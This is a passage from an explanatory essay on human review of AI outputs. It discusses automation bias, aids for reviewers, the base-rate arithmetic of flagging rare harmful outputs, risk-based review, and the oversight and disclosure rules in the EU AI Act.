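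This is stronger evidence on aids than the highlighting study, because real models produced the warnings. The size of the benefit is uncertain, with an interval running from almost nothing to a large gain. The physicians also got both parts of the aid together, so it is unclear which part helped. Another limitation is that the researchers chose the errors. When a model makes its own mistake, other models may make the same one, just as automated judges can miss the same errors. The aid would then show a green light for a wrong answer, giving the physician another reason to trust it.

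### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. The method suits making a diagnosis or reading an X-ray, where the decision is a few words long, but not reviewing long texts, because a doctor who has already written a full reply no longer needs the AI's draft.

A doctor could instead note the two or three things the reply must contain, then check for them. For the child with ketoacidosis, the only item would have been to go to hospital at once. This would be quick and would help most with omissions, but it would not help a doctor who had failed to recognise the emergency.

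Participants in the MIT and Accenture experiment were free to discard ChatGPT's draft, but their final summaries were 60% to 80% identical to it.

Asking the model to explain its answer is less dependable. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the model's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the exact paragraph of a court decision meets this condition because a reviewer can open it in seconds, whereas a page of confidently worded legal reasoning takes about as much work to check as to write.

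### A million outputs

The number of outputs is often a bigger obstacle than the reviewers' skill. Suppose a chatbot produces a million outputs, 0.1% of them harmful, and a check catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The check would catch 900 harmful outputs, miss 100, and wrongly flag 9,990 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
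| Passed | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |

The check finds 900 harmful outputs but raises 9,990 false alarms, so only about 1 flag in 12 is correct. Harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms. Improving the catch rate to 99% would find just 90 more harmful outputs and would not reduce the false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help reviewers much more, because nearly half of the flags would then be correct.

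Spending a minute on each of the 10,890 flagged outputs would take a person about 180 hours. Reading all million outputs at that rate would take more than 16,000 hours, or about eight years for one full-time reviewer, and might not be more accurate. A reviewer who made mistakes at the same rates as the people in the tweet study would catch about 910 harmful outputs and wrongly flag almost 220,000 harmless ones.

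The person who reads the flags will also make mistakes. If she recognised only a third of the harmful outputs flagged, 700 of the original 1,000 would still get through. She might do better than Biro's physicians, since a flag is a warning to look closely. But after eleven false alarms in a row, she might start dismissing flags without reading them. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid.

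The experiments on doctors don't show how well reviewers catch rare errors, because errors in those experiments were common. In Qazi's trial, half of the recommendations given to the second group were wrong. Someone who reads a thousand harmless outputs for every harmful one has much less reason to stay alert.

### Reviewing only what matters most

A company can avoid most of the work of reviewing outputs by checking only those that could do serious damage. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives a million answers a year, mostly about visiting hours and parking, and 10,000 of them are about doses of medicine. A pharmacist who spent five minutes on each answer about doses could check them all in about 830 hours. Checking all million answers at that rate would take more than 83,000 hours. The pharmacist would also have time to look up each dose and would be working in a field she knows.

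Accenture does something similar with its own AI projects. According to Stackpole, in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, each project's owner answers four questions that help set the project's risk level, and a higher level triggers extra oversight. One weakness is that the owner presumably wants the project to go ahead.

Sorting by subject can also miss dangerous answers. Even an answer about parking could send someone with chest pain to the wrong entrance. The hospital would still need to check a random sample of the answers that nobody normally reviews, just as auditors need to read some of the outputs that every automated judge has passed.

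### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that help employers choose job applicants or help judges research the law. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a term the article uses explicitly.

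Awareness is a modest requirement. The physicians in Qazi's trial had spent 20 hours learning about the limits of AI, and their diagnoses were still much worse when the advice was wrong. In the highlighting experiment, people caught more errors without feeling any more aware of them. Developers would probably achieve more by building in some of the aids described above, which Article 14 allows but doesn't specify. The article is much more concrete about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

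Article 14 would have applied from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. Most of the chatbots discussed so far would not count as high-risk in ordinary use. Software that helps a judge research case law is high-risk, but a chatbot that a law firm uses to draft its own motions is not.

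Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026 and is much broader. Anyone who uses AI professionally to generate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that AI generated it. Disclosure isn't required if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The exemption makes sense as a rule about responsibility, since newspaper readers care more about who stands behind an article than about which software wrote it. But it is a weak safeguard for accuracy, because it sets no standard for how thorough the review has to be. An editor who opens every source and one who skims for typos could both claim the exemption and publish without a label. This is close to what Green warned about, and readers also lose a label that would have alerted them to check the references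 themselves.
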